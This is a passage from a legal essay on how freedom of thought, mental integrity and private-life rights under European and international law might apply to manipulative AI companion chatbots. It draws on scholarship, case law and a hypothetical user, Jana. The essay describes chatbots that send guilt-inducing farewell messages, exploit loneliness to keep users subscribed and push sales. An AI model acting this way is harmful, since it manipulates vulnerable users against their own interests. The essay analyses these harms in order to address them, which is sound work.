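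The declaration is soft law, and the OSCE says it does not necessarily endorse the contents. The breadth of the claim is a bigger weakness. A student who lets a chatbot write all her essays may well lose some creativity, but few lawyers would call that a violation of a right as strong as the ban on torture. The four officials do not say when influence is too slight to count.

### The threshold problem

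*Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1997 warning by the legal scholar Malcolm Evans that a broad right to freedom of thought could ban advertising outright. If the right covers every attempt to change people's minds by means other than reasons, then companion apps violate it when they try to make users feel guilty for saying goodnight, and so do shops that charge €9.99 to make a price look smaller and charities that open an appeal with a photograph of one crying child.

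A higher threshold would make the right too narrow. If it applied only when someone lost control of their own thinking, it would cover forced drugging but hardly anything a chatbot does. People whose political opinions shifted after talking to a chatbot could still have disagreed with it, and people who stayed on a companion app after it tried to make them feel guilty for leaving could still have closed it.

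Scholars have proposed several solutions. Most of them wrote about neurotechnology, such as brain scans and brain stimulation, so their proposals need to be tested on cases involving conversations with AI.

#### Counting only serious interference

Bublitz keeps a broad definition of thought, which includes reasoning, remembering and imagining, but narrows the right by requiring the interference to be serious. As Rollnert-Liern explains, this gives the mind two layers of protection. The qualified rights to privacy and to physical and mental integrity cover any non-trivial interference, which a state may sometimes justify. Freedom of thought adds absolute protection once the interference is serious enough.

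Bublitz cares most about the means of influence, which he places on a spectrum from ordinary persuasion to brain stimulation. Subliminal images are unacceptable because viewers cannot notice them and so cannot resist them. Repetitive advertising is a borderline case, since it wears down people's judgment but leaves them able to ignore it. Companion chatbots probably belong near repetitive advertising. The user reads every word, but the pressure can last for months and adapts to what she has revealed about herself.

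Ligthart objects that a judge who decides whether an interference is serious enough must look at all the circumstances, which brings back the weighing that an absolute right is supposed to exclude. This is true, but European law already allows it elsewhere. The ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute, but it applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity, which depends partly on the victim's age and health. In *Freedom of thought*, Ligthart and van de Pol (2025) themselves draw on the case law on this ban when they suggest looking at the mental effects, the method used, the victim's vulnerability and the context.

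Bublitz also asks whether the person exerting the influence is exercising an important right of their own, which raises a further difficulty. A chatbot company would answer that it is exercising freedom of expression. If that answer can succeed, the user's right is to some extent weighed against the company's, even when the influence bypasses the user's reasoning.

Other versions of the threshold would treat chatbots differently. Nora Hertz, who also borrows from the case law on torture, looks at an intervention's impact, intention and context. Her emphasis on intention would exclude many AI companies, because they rarely intend to weaken anyone's thinking. *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Keese and Leiser, 2025) offers a test designed for the internet. Its factors are whether the influence was hidden, whether it targeted a vulnerability,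 how significant the affected thought was, and how often and how long the influence continued. Frequency and duration distinguish a companion app from a billboard, so this test suits the evidence better than the others do. Judges would still have to decide what to do when the factors conflict, such as when a hidden tactic affects only a trivial choice.

#### Protecting only important thoughts

In *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?*, Ligthart (2025) argues that the right to freedom of thought mainly covers thoughts with a major impact on how a person lives, such as political, philosophical and scientific views. Deciding which socks to wear would normally fall outside it. Delegates added "thought" to the Universal Declaration because earlier drafts, which mentioned only religion and conscience, left such views out. The European Court of Human Rights has also repeatedly held that Article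 9 covers only views with a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance".

Bublitz replies that the Court developed this formula in cases about outward conduct. Someone who may act on a belief can gain exemptions from laws that bind everyone else, such as those requiring military service, so judges have reason to be strict about which beliefs qualify. That reason does not apply to unexpressed thoughts, which exempt nobody from the law. Ligthart answers that Article 9 protects the outward manifestation of religion and belief but leaves the expression of thoughts to another article, so the Court must mean inner thought when it applies its formula to "thought". Ligthart is probably right about the existing case law, though he accepts that a broader reading might be desirable.

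Applied to AI, the narrow definition would exclude most ordinary advertising from the right, since choices such as which shampoo to buy matter little to most people's lives. It would cover political advertising, so courts would still need a threshold for deciding which campaign tactics amount to interference. It might also exclude some of the worst chatbot harms, such as those to users who let a chatbot judge their partner for them. A belief about whether to trust a partner matters a great deal to the person who holds it, but it is not obviously a "view" with cogency and cohesion. Ligthart now agrees that a threshold for interference may be a suitable way to limit the right.

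#### An absolute core and a qualified outer part

Another option is to stop treating the whole right as absolute. Ligthart's *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025) proposes a small number of implied limits on some of its elements, none of which may damage the right's essence. In Rollnert-Liern's more detailed account, freedom from punishment for one's thoughts would remain absolute, but a state could perhaps justify altering someone's thoughts if this was necessary and proportionate, either to restore the thinking of a person who cannot consent or to prevent serious and imminent harm. Judges would identify the essence by asking how close an interference comes to the values behind the Convention, such as democracy, pluralism and personal autonomy.

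These exceptions deal well with forced psychiatric treatment, Ligthart's main concern, but they barely cover advertising. A manipulative advert neither restores anyone's reason nor prevents a disaster, so if it interferes with the right, the exceptions cannot justify it. Ligthart's scheme therefore still relies on a narrow definition of "thought" to keep ordinary commerce lawful. Judges could add an exception for commercial speech, but the outer part of the right would then closely resemble the right to private life, which users already have.

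The American legal scholar Nita Farahany proposes a similar split, but within a new right to cognitive liberty, which would combine absolute freedom of thought with qualified rights to mental privacy and self-determination. Bublitz objects that lawmakers would probably make a new right weaker than the one that already exists in law.

Rollnert-Liern would keep the label "absolute" but change its meaning. Any interference with the mind would be presumed unlawful, and whoever interfered would have to prove that an equally important interest justified it in that case. Shifting the burden of proof would help chatbot users, since companies hold most of the records. But Rollnert-Liern is concerned with brain interventions, which are rare enough that a presumption against them would cause few problems. If the presumption also covered conversation, and thought were defined as broadly as Rollnert-Liern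 favours, every advertiser and campaigner would have to justify trying to influence people. It is also hard to see how a right that gives way to strong enough reasons differs from a strictly protected qualified right. In her reply to Bublitz's lecture, Hengameh Saberi made the related point that calling a right absolute does not guarantee that it will protect anyone in practice.

Bublitz's threshold, with factors like those of Keese and Leiser, is the most workable of these answers for AI. It would cover a system that secretly exploits a vulnerable person's weaknesses over a long period and leave most other influence to the qualified rights.

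### What the state would have to do

A user who complains about a company also has to show that the state failed to protect her. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues describe only the negative side of freedom of thought, the duty not to interfere, as absolute. A state would have some choice in how it met its positive obligation to protect people. This partly answers Evans's warning, because a state would not violate the right every time an advert misled somebody. But no government may decide that private torture is worth tolerating for the sake of the economy, and the same would be true of manipulative advertising if it really did breach an absolute right.

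The European Court's cases on religious persuasion suggest where a line might fall. People may discuss their beliefs with others but may not put improper pressure on those in distress or need. An app that uses a person's loneliness to influence them comes close to applying such pressure. But the leading cases, *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993) and *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), concerned whether Greece could punish people for trying to convert others. They therefore support a government that wants to ban such pressure, but are weaker authority for a user who wants to force a reluctant government to act. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues think the line between permissible and undue influence may be better drawn for each context than at the level of human rights, which is an argument for detailed legislation.

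### The United States

American judges have praised freedom of thought but have not made it a separate right that people can readily enforce. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene material at home, because government has no business controlling people's minds. Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, points out that it remains unclear whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers thoughts nobody has expressed. Even if it does, the state action doctrine would stop a user from relying on it against a private company. The US has ratified the Covenant, but on the understanding that Articles 18 and 19 do not take effect in American courts without further legislation.

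The First Amendment may even help AI companies. Cheong describes a 2014 case in which a federal court in New York ruled for the Chinese search engine Baidu, accused of suppressing material about China's democracy movement. The court treated search rankings as protected editorial judgment. An AI company could argue that a law against manipulative chatbots likewise restricts its speech. That argument is weaker against a narrow ban on deceiving customers, because American law gives misleading commercial speech little protection.

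Cheong would revive freedom of thought as a guide for regulating AI and define manipulation without reference to intent. This definition would cover harmful behaviour that emerges from training without anyone planning it. For enforcement, Cheong would rely on review boards and professional ethics rules for developers, but does not expect them to eliminate manipulation.

### Jana's claim

Under the European Convention, Jana would claim that her state had failed to protect her freedom of thought from the company. Her vote involves the kind of thought this freedom protects, since the European Court has described the intention to vote for a party as belonging to the forum internum. But she asked for the advice, the chatbot gave its reasons openly, and she still agrees with the result, so a single false claim would probably not amount to manipulation. The farewell messages and the sales pitch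 are better evidence, because they played on her loneliness for months and served a purpose she could not see. She would have a respectable case under Keese and Leiser's factors. Ligthart would probably not consider a decision to keep an app or pay €20 a month important enough. She might also fail to meet Bublitz's threshold, because a court could say that she remained able to stop and eventually did. If she won, she could expect a finding against the state and perhaps modest compensation from it, but no order making the company repay her €160. The judges would most likely leave freedom of thought undecided and turn to her right to private life.

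## Reinterpreting mental integrity and private life

Judges who prefer not to decide a case on freedom of thought usually turn to Article 8 of the European Convention, the right to respect for private life. Article 8 is a qualified right, so its text offers less protection. But the European Court has applied it to psychological harm for decades, including harm between private individuals, so a chatbot user can cite similar cases. The EU also has a separate right to mental integrity, which is more clearly worded but has far less case law.

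### Two texts that protect the mind

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". Mental integrity is a person's interest in not having their mind altered or harmed without consent. The rest of the article covers medicine and biology, where it requires informed consent to treatment and bans eugenics, reproductive cloning and making money from the human body.

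The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law. A user therefore can't normally sue a company for breaching Article 3, though she can ask a judge applying an EU law such as the GDPR to interpret that law in line with the Charter. The EU's Court of Justice has let workers rely on the Charter's right to paid leave directly against private employers. Whether it would do the same for mental integrity is untested. States may limit the right by law if the limit is proportionate and leaves the right's essence intact.

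The European Convention on Human Rights does not mention mental integrity. The Court derived it from "private life" in *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), and its guide to Article 8 now treats psychological integrity as one of the main parts of private life. Nearly all the useful precedents are under Article 8, so a claim about a chatbot would depend mostly on them.

### Patients and victims of violence

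Many of these precedents concern medical treatment against a person's will. In *X v. Finland* (2012) the Court accepted that a state may sometimes medicate a mentally ill patient by force to protect her or others, but only under clear legal guidelines and with access to a judge. In *Vavřička v. the Czech Republic* (2021) it upheld fines and exclusion from nursery school for families who refused compulsory vaccination, finding that the policy interfered with private life but was a proportionate way to protect children's health.

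Other cases concern violence and abuse, some with little or no physical contact. In *Volodina v. Russia (no. 2)* (2021), a man published his partner's intimate photographs, tracked her movements and threatened her online. In *F.O. v. Croatia* (2021), a teacher insulted a pupil in front of his class, and the Court had no doubt that this affected the pupil's psychological well-being. Words alone can therefore engage Article 8. In both cases, though, the words were openly hostile, whereas companion chatbots cause harm through affectionate messages.

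Indian law professors Krishna Deo Singh Chauhan and Sidharth Chauhan argue in *Defending Minds From Algorithms* (Millennium Post) that AI "partners" can fall outside traditional ideas of mental integrity because they neither coerce anyone nor cause immediate clinical harm. They want a right that covers influence people cannot detect or resist and binds companies directly, since a right against the state alone would miss the main source of the threat.

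### How serious the harm must be

Under Article 8, the applicant has to show that the act seriously affected their private life. The Court usually decides this together with whether there was an interference at all. In *Vučina v. Croatia* (2019), a magazine printed a woman's photograph and wrongly identified her as the mayor's wife. The Court accepted that this might have distressed her but found it too minor to raise an issue under Article 8.

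One guilt-inducing message at bedtime would surely fall below the threshold, but months of them might not. The closest comparison is probably *Špadijer v. Montenegro* (2021), in which the Court applied Article 8 to workplace bullying that had damaged the applicant's psychological well-being. That case also involved a physical assault, so it only partly supports a claim based on conversation.

Besides severity, the Court may ask whether anyone meant to do harm. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), it held that Article 8 did not apply to a man seriously injured in a road accident, because he had chosen to take part in an activity in public, traffic rules had reduced the risk, and nobody had used violence intending to hurt him. AI companies could cite this case, but a user could answer that her conversations were private and that no rules reduce the risks of companion apps as thoroughly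 as traffic law reduces the risks of driving.

She also cannot avoid the problem by complaining of inhuman treatment instead. Bürli (2019), in *Grand Chamber limits the scope of Article 3 for non-state ill-treatment*, criticises the same judgment for holding that Article 3 of the Convention (not the Charter), which bans such treatment, requires states to investigate private ill-treatment only if it was intentional.

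### From a private chatbot to the state

*X and Y v. the Netherlands* and *Bărbulescu v. Romania* show two ways a state can be held responsible for what a private party did.

In the first case, a relative of the director of a private care home sexually assaulted Ms Y, a 16-year-old with a mental disability who lived there. Dutch law required the victim to file the criminal complaint herself. Ms Y was not capable of doing so, and her father could not do it for her. The Court held that a civil claim for damages was not enough protection against an act this grave, and that the Netherlands had failed her by leaving this gap in its criminal law.

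In *Bărbulescu*, the workplace-monitoring case, the law existed but Romania's courts applied it badly. An employer had recorded an employee's messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using a work account privately. The Romanian courts accepted the dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights found, by eleven votes to six, that they had not struck a fair balance between the employee's privacy and the employer's interests.

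A chatbot claim would go through these steps:

1. The user first tries the remedies in her own country, by suing the company or asking a regulator to act.
2. If she fails, she has to show that the harm was serious enough for Article 8 to apply.
3. She identifies what the state did wrong. Either no law gave her a workable claim, as in *X and Y*, or judges dismissed her claim without properly examining it, as in *Bărbulescu*.
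4. The Court decides how much the state had to do. The state would probably get wide latitude, because the harm falls short of serious violence and few European countries have yet settled how to treat companion chatbots.
5. The Court looks for a fair balance, which includes the interests of other users. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, note reported benefits for loneliness and mental health, which a government could cite against strict rules.

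*Bărbulescu* is also useful for the fifth step. The Court said the national judges should have checked whether the employer gave advance notice of the monitoring, how intrusive it was, whether there was a legitimate reason for it, whether a milder method would have worked, what consequences it had, and whether there were safeguards. Most of these questions carry over easily. For example, a judge could ask whether a companion app warned its users that it would press them to stay, and whether the company could have kept its customers without that pressure. The comparison is imperfect because the Court stressed that employees are legally subordinate to their employers, and app users are not.

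The six dissenting judges thought the majority should have asked the broader question of whether Romanian law as a whole protected the employee, who could also have complained to the data protection authority or sued for damages. A government facing a chatbot claim would make the same point about any consumer or data protection remedy that the user had not tried. It could also point to any new remedies its parliament had adopted. *Addictive by Design?* (Steigman, 2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero to treat harmful companion design as a product defect. A state with such a law would have a good defence in Strasbourg, and its users would have much less need to bring claims there.

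*K.U. v. Finland* (2008) may help with the problem of proof. Someone had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in a child's name, and the Court found a violation because Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify who had posted it. A user who cannot obtain a company's internal tests could argue that her state has likewise left her unable to prove her case, although her claim would be weaker because the harm is less serious.

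### Chatbots as "quasi-neurotechnologies"

Alessandro Mantelero, who teaches law at the Polytechnic University of Turin, thinks that addictive chatbots and social networks should get stricter treatment than other software. In MediaLaws' *When the brain is the target* (2026), he calls them "quasi-neurotechnologies". UNESCO's work on neurotechnology emphasises devices that connect to the brain, and Mantelero objects that this overlooks products that use knowledge of how the brain works to change behaviour without touching the body. He argues that such products primarily engage freedom of thought, but also engage mental integrity under Article 3 of the Charter because inducing an addiction changes how the brain functions. He adds that lawmakers wrote mental integrity into the Charter precisely to deal with technologies that interfere with the brain in ways the law on bodily harm did not adequately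 cover.

The comparison with neurotechnology is doubtful. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* quotes an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council, which finds neurotechnologies distinctive because they expose a person's cognitive processes, alter them directly and bypass conscious control. A companion chatbot can infer a great deal about its user's state of mind from what she types, but it affects her only through words she reads. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments often noticed that the farewell messages were manipulative, which suggests they kept some conscious control.

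Another problem is that football and gossip also act on the brain's reward system. Mantelero accepts that many stimuli affect brain activity, so the right needs a threshold. He says that designs which lead to addiction, or worsen a mental illness until the user dies, have clearly crossed it. That threshold is sensible, but it measures how badly the user was hurt, much like the test under Article 8, and would work equally well without the new label. The label may be more useful to regulators, as an argument for including chatbots in the rules they are already writing for brain devices.

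### The defence that users chose the risk

Companies often argue that users knew what the service was and used it voluntarily, as tobacco companies argued about smokers. Mantelero replies that a choice is voluntary only if nothing has impaired the person's ability to make it, and addiction impairs that ability. A company therefore cannot rely on a user's repeated choices to open the app if its own design produced the compulsion.

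This works for someone whose addiction is established. It does not explain why her first weeks of use were involuntary, and it offers little to the many people who rely on a chatbot without being addicted.

The Strasbourg case law offers a second answer, which does not depend on addiction. *Vilnes v. Norway* (2013) concerned divers who had worked for private companies in the North Sea and whose health was later damaged. They had chosen a dangerous job, but the companies used different decompression tables, which set how fast a diver may return to the surface, and treated them as business secrets. The Court found that Norway had violated Article 8 by failing to make sure that the divers had the information they needed to judge the risk. An AI company that knows from its own tests that certain messages keep lonely people in the app, and does not tell them, is in a similar position. The state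 would then have a duty to require disclosure, and that duty is narrow and precise enough for the Court to impose.

Companies could cite *Baytüre v. Turkey* (2013) in their defence, as well as *Tănase*. In *Baytüre*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint that the state had not compensated people injured by a vaccine they had been free to refuse. But companies could not use the principle that nobody may complain under Article 8 of the foreseeable consequences of their own misconduct, because the Court's guide confines it to unlawful conduct and talking to a chatbot is legal.

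### How well Article 8 fits each harm

These rights fit best where a user has an injury that a doctor can diagnose. In *Bensaid v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the Court called mental stability an "indispensable precondition" for enjoying private life. But the applicant, a man with schizophrenia facing deportation to Algeria, lost because the predicted harm to his health was too speculative. A user with a medical record of depression or insomnia that began during heavy chatbot use would have a stronger claim, but she would still have to show that the chatbot caused her condition.

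If a user dies, the right to life applies instead. In *Tănase*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state normally meets its duty over unintended deaths and life-threatening injuries by providing a civil claim. The state may have to open a criminal investigation in exceptional cases, such as when a private person voluntarily and recklessly disregarded their legal duties. Evidence that a company ignored warnings about suicidal users could bring a case within this exception if the law had placed a relevant duty on the company.

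Manipulation that causes no illness is a harder case, since it has to reach the severity threshold through its persistence and its effects on the person's relationships or work. Money lost to a manipulative sales pitch would not be enough on its own.

Lost skills are an even weaker basis for a claim. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* observes that public debate has concentrated on visible harms, such as compulsive use and suicides, while users may also stop exercising cognitive capacities that they depend on. Such a claim is arguable because the Court says that Article 8 protects personal development and autonomy. But in *Vavřička* the Court acknowledged that children excluded from nursery school had lost an important chance to acquire social and learning skills, and still found no violation, partly because the loss followed directly from their parents' choice. A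 company would argue that an adult who let a chatbot write all her letters also lost her skills through her own choice. School pupils have a better claim, because the Court requires states to put children's best interests at the centre of decisions about their development. Even so, a drop in maths results like the one in the Turkish experiment falls far short of a serious effect on private life.

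Article 8 fits diffuse effects on belief worst of all. Someone whose political opinion moved a few points after talking to a chatbot has suffered no injury to her psychological well-being, even if she could prove the shift. In *Botta v. Italy* (1998), a disabled man complained that private beaches were inaccessible to him, and the Court found the right he asserted too broad and indeterminate to have a direct link with his private life. The Court would reject a general right to an undistorted climate of opinion for the same reason.

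In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Swiss climate case, the Court allowed an association to sue without showing that any member was individually a victim. It justified this exception by the special features of climate change, so the exception may not extend to AI. The Court also based its decision on reliable evidence of a serious threat, and research on whether AI narrows the range of people's opinions has produced no comparable evidence.

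### The right to health as a supplement

The right to health can cover some harms that fall below the Article 8 threshold. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health. States must protect people from companies that endanger their health, and can do so through safety standards, warnings or research before anyone has an injury serious enough for a court. For AI products that may affect mental health without being addictive, Mantelero likewise relies on assessing and reducing risks in advance, including large-scale risks to young and vulnerable people.

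The right to health suits harms from dependence, where small effects on many users may add up to a public health problem. It is little help with manipulation that leaves people well, or with changes in belief, because a misinformed person can still be healthy. The right is also hard to enforce. The Covenant lets states realise it progressively, within their resources, and the European Convention contains no right to health as such, although the Court has derived some health duties from Articles 2 and 8. Under a separate treaty, the European Social Charter, trade unions and other organisations can bring collective complaints against states that have accepted this procedure, and they need no individual victim to do so. The resulting decisions cannot award a user damages against a company.

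### Jana's claim

Jana would first sue the company at home for her €160 and for damages for her distress. If her country's law gave her a fair chance of winning, the state would have met its duty and she would have no Article 8 case, even if she lost. If instead the judge dismissed her claim because she had accepted the terms, without looking at the farewell messages, she could complain against her state in Strasbourg, using *Bărbulescu* as her model. She would have to prove that the chatbot's conduct seriously affected her private life, and her best evidence would be her chat history, a doctor's note about the weeks of sleeplessness, and testimony from her sister. The promotion would help only if she could show that the chatbot's advice caused her to refuse it, and her vote would not help. If the state argued that she used the app freely, she could answer that the terms included a warning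 about wrong answers but none about messages that the engineers knew kept people in the app. Her chances would be better than under freedom of thought, but it would be doubtful whether the harm was severe enough. A win would again mean a judgment against the state, possibly with no compensation. Bărbulescu claimed nearly €60,000 in lost wages and €200,000 for other harm, and received €1,365 towards his costs. In some countries Jana could use the judgment to reopen her case against the company, which is the only way a Strasbourg win could help her recover the €160.

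## How far old rights can be stretched

Jana would have a better case under freedom of thought or private life if judges read those rights more broadly than they have so far. But judges must follow international law's rules for interpreting treaties, and if a court strays too far from them, governments may be unwilling to carry out its judgments.

### The rules of interpretation

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to act in good faith and to consider a treaty's words, their context, and the treaty's object and purpose. They may also consider later agreements between the states, how the states have applied the treaty, and other rules of international law. They can fall back on the drafting records, mainly when the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

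Shany (2025), in *How far can you go?*, traces a treaty's meaning to three sources: the text the states agreed on, the drafters' common intention for what it should achieve, and the parties' legitimate expectations, meaning what member states can fairly expect of the treaty today. Those expectations can change as society does, whereas the drafters' intention is fixed. Many states join a treaty they did not help write, which is one reason the drafting records carry limited weight. A reading is strongest when all three sources support it, but courts often rely on the text alone.

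Courts have more room to reinterpret human rights treaties than most other treaties. A treaty that fixes a border has to be stable, but phrases such as "inhuman treatment" can cover new situations, and courts treat the treaties that contain them as "living instruments". Judges give more weight to the drafters' general aims, such as protecting private life, than to the particular threats the drafters had in mind. This is how they came to apply the right to respect for the home to air pollution, and freedom of conscience to people who refuse military service.

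The limits of interpretation are harder to define. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that wording that is general enough can cover situations its drafters never thought of. In 1966 its successor, the International Court of Justice, warned that rights "cannot be presumed to exist merely because it might seem desirable". Shany draws the line between an old interest that faces a new technology and an interest the drafters never considered. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects expression through "any other media", so applying it to the internet was easy. Reading a broad right to transparent algorithms into the right to privacy would be what Shany calls "ultra-dynamic interpretation", and many states would regard it as rewriting the treaty.

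### Two German rights

Courts have nevertheless drawn important digital rights from texts that do not mention computers. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* concerned a census that required everyone to answer questions about their religious affiliation, job, journey to work and rent, or be fined. The Census Act also let officials compare some of the answers with the population registers and pass individual records, without names, to other authorities.

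The Court first considered the more specific rights and found that none of them applied to the census. Freedom of faith has an exception for official statistics. The inviolability of the home stops officials from entering or bugging a house, but not from asking about it. Freedom of expression protects opinions, and the census asked only for facts.

The judges then turned to the general right of personality, which they had already derived from the constitution's clauses on human dignity and the free development of one's personality. They reasoned that a computer can store answers indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with other records into a profile that the person cannot check. People who do not know who knows what about them cannot plan their lives freely. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attended a demonstration may stay at home, which harms both that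 person and democracy. The Court concluded that individuals may in principle decide for themselves on the disclosure and use of their personal data, which it called "informational self-determination".

The state can limit the new right only under a clear statute and for an overriding public interest. When it collects data about identifiable people for administrative purposes, it must also state the purpose and use the data only for that purpose. Other safeguards include notifying people, deleting data and having independent data protection officers. The Court upheld the census itself, subject to extra safeguards, but struck down most of the provisions on comparing and sharing the data.

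The most useful part of the judgment for AI harms is that nobody had to prove an injury. The Court was protecting the conditions in which people can make up their own minds, which is close to protecting epistemic autonomy. But it confined its ruling to data that the state forces people to hand over, and Jana confides in a chatbot voluntarily.

In the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 27 February 2008*, the judges had to go further. North Rhine-Westphalia had authorised its domestic intelligence agency to hack secretly into people's computers. The complainants included a journalist, an active member of the left-wing party Die Linke and a lawyer who represented asylum seekers. The Court again went through the existing rights:

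- The privacy of telecommunications covers messages in transit, but not files that the recipient has stored.
- The inviolability of the home protects a place. An agency can hack a laptop anywhere, often without knowing where it is.
- Informational self-determination, the Court's own creation from 1983, protects people against particular acts of data collection. An agency inside someone's computer obtains so much at once that it hardly needs to collect anything else.

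To fill the gap, the Court derived a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. It again relied on the general right of personality, which it said serves partly to fill gaps that new technology opens. The new right covers computers and multifunction phones if they hold enough personal data to reveal essential aspects of someone's life. Officials may infiltrate such a system only if specific facts point to a danger to life, limb, liberty or the foundations of the state, and they normally need a judge's order. The Court declared the state's hacking power void.

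Abel and Schafer (2009), in *The German Constitutional Court on the Right in Confidentiality and Integrity*, describe the result as a new constitutional right, whereas the Court called it a "manifestation" of an old one. The label made no difference to the complainants, but it matters to anyone who thinks only legislators should create rights, because the judges didn't need a vote in parliament.

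The 2008 right would probably not help the user of a companion chatbot. It protects systems that users regard as their own and expect to control, and a companion normally runs on the company's servers. The Court's method is more promising. A German court could ask which rights a manipulative app affects, show what each fails to cover, and derive protection for a person's judgment from the same general right of personality. But international judges have no general right that is recognized as a way to fill gaps. The nearest equivalent is the right to respect for private life.

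### The right to be forgotten

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction held to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices. *Google Spain*, a note from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reports that the Spanish data protection agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published them lawfully, but upheld the one against Google.

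In *Google Spain and Google* (2014), the European Court of Justice interpreted the EU's 1995 data protection directive. The directive allowed people to have data erased if a company was processing it in breach of the rules, and to object to processing on compelling grounds. The Court read these provisions in light of the EU Charter rights to private life and to the protection of personal data.

In Google Spain, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that Google decides why and how its search engine processes data, and so is responsible for that processing. A search for someone's name also produces a structured profile that would otherwise be very hard to assemble, so it intrudes on private life separately from the newspaper page it links to. Processing that was lawful at first can become unlawful when the data is no longer relevant.

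The Court therefore added a duty that the directive did not spell out. If the person asks, a search engine must remove such links from the results for their name, even if the page is true, lawful and still online and the link has done them no harm. The duty does not apply where the public has a stronger interest in finding the information, for instance because the person plays a role in public life.

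The Greek, Austrian and Polish governments and the European Commission had argued against a general right of this kind, and only Spain and Italy supported Costeja González on the point. The reading stood anyway, and two years later EU lawmakers wrote an express right to erasure into the GDPR, under a heading that includes "right to be forgotten".

Unlike an applicant in Strasbourg, Costeja González could enforce his right against the company, because the directive already placed duties on companies and the Charter only affected how the Court read those duties. When a company causes the harm, judges can therefore achieve more by using a fundamental right to stretch a statute than by stretching the right alone, provided a suitable statute exists.

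Shany is less comfortable with the judgment. "Personal data" means any information about an identifiable person, which covers much more than private life, and there is little sign that the drafters of any human rights treaty meant to suppress accurate, lawfully published information. Shany has less difficulty with how the European Court of Human Rights links the right to be forgotten to the protection of reputation, which the Covenant expressly mentions.

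A later case suggests that the European Court of Justice is also somewhat cautious. In *Schufa* (2023), a case about automated credit scores, the court's adviser linked the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to the Charter, but the judges did not mention the Charter in their decision. Shany suspects that they doubted whether it could support such a right, but they may simply have found the GDPR sufficient.

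### When one right covers too much

Stretching an old right successfully causes another problem, because the right can absorb many distinct protections and become what Shany calls a "mega-human right". The main example is privacy, which now covers intimate spaces, police searches, reputation, sexual and reproductive choices, air pollution, forced evictions and data protection. Some lawyers would add the right to a human decision.

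The right to privacy covers protections with different purposes. Keeping neighbours from looking in has little in common with giving people control over their data, so the purpose of privacy no longer helps a judge much in deciding a new case. Shany also argues that such a broad right gives too little guidance to the people and companies that have to respect it, and that no single official or commission can monitor it properly. Adding protection against manipulative chatbots would make these problems worse.

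The European Court of Human Rights has partly solved the problem of guidance by dividing its Article 8 case law into separate strands. An employer can learn from *Bărbulescu* how it may monitor staff without reading the Article 8 cases on air pollution. The Court could develop a similar strand for chatbots, but that would take several cases, and companies would have little guidance until then.

Shany also worries that fitting a new interest into an old right may distort the interest. If the right to internet access is only a branch of freedom of expression, it does little for people who need the internet to find work or use public services. Similarly, people object to an algorithm deciding their case mainly because they want fairness, an explanation and a say in the decision, which have little to do with privacy. A right against manipulation drawn from Article 8 would carry the same risk.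 Judges would ask how badly the manipulation affected someone's private life, when the better question may be whether the company bypassed that person's reasoning.

### Judges without a mandate

States may also question who authorised an ambitious reading of a treaty. They agreed to its text, and they may see a court that adds substantial duties as legislating without being elected. Shany thinks courts have recognised few digital human rights in binding judgments partly because they fear this reaction.

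It is reasonable to fear that governments will resist rulings that stretch old rights. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in the *KlimaSeniorinnen* climate case, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. International courts depend on governments to comply with their judgments. A judgment on AI could meet even more resistance, because it would affect companies that governments are competing to attract.

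Judges can reduce the risk by moving in small steps, and Shany offers five questions for deciding whether a step is too large. Did the drafters intend the provision to adapt over time? Does the new reading protect an old interest or a completely new one? Would it produce a mega-right? Would it depart from the core of the provision? Do the states party to the treaty support it?

By these tests, manipulation fits existing rights better than Shany suggests. Shany says the regulation of people's interactions with AI systems is an interest too new for the drafters to have considered. Yet the drafters of the Universal Declaration discussed propaganda, and the Covenant protects opinion against "interference" without restricting that word to particular means. A chatbot that exploits someone's loneliness to influence her threatens an interest they knew about. Emotional dependence on software is harder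 to fit under existing rights, and a general decline in skills or in the variety of opinions is harder still. The last test is hard to meet for all these harms, because few states have said whether they think existing treaties cover them.

Shany concludes that modest extensions of existing rights are legitimate. For broader digital rights, Shany again prefers soft law, which could eventually change what states expect of the existing treaties. Scientific uncertainty about the effects of new technology is another reason to proceed gradually, and it applies fairly strongly to companion chatbots.

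### Why many lawyers would rather stretch

Writing a new treaty takes a very long time, though it might seem more honest than reading new duties into an old one. Shany notes that states concluded the last major global human rights treaty, on enforced disappearance, in 2006, and that nobody is seriously considering a protocol on digital rights to any of the main regional treaties. Protocol No. 15 to the European Convention, which made modest changes to procedure and the preamble, opened for signature in 2013 and came into force only in 2021. Companion chatbots became popular in less time. Hostile governments might also use negotiations on a new text to weaken existing standards.

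Another argument for relying on existing rights is tactical. A government that campaigns for a new right against AI manipulation seems to concede that existing rights do not cover it, and the next company or state to face a complaint could quote that concession in court. Shany points out that this reasoning is self-fulfilling, because the more often lawyers insist that no new treaty is necessary, the less likely states are to negotiate one.

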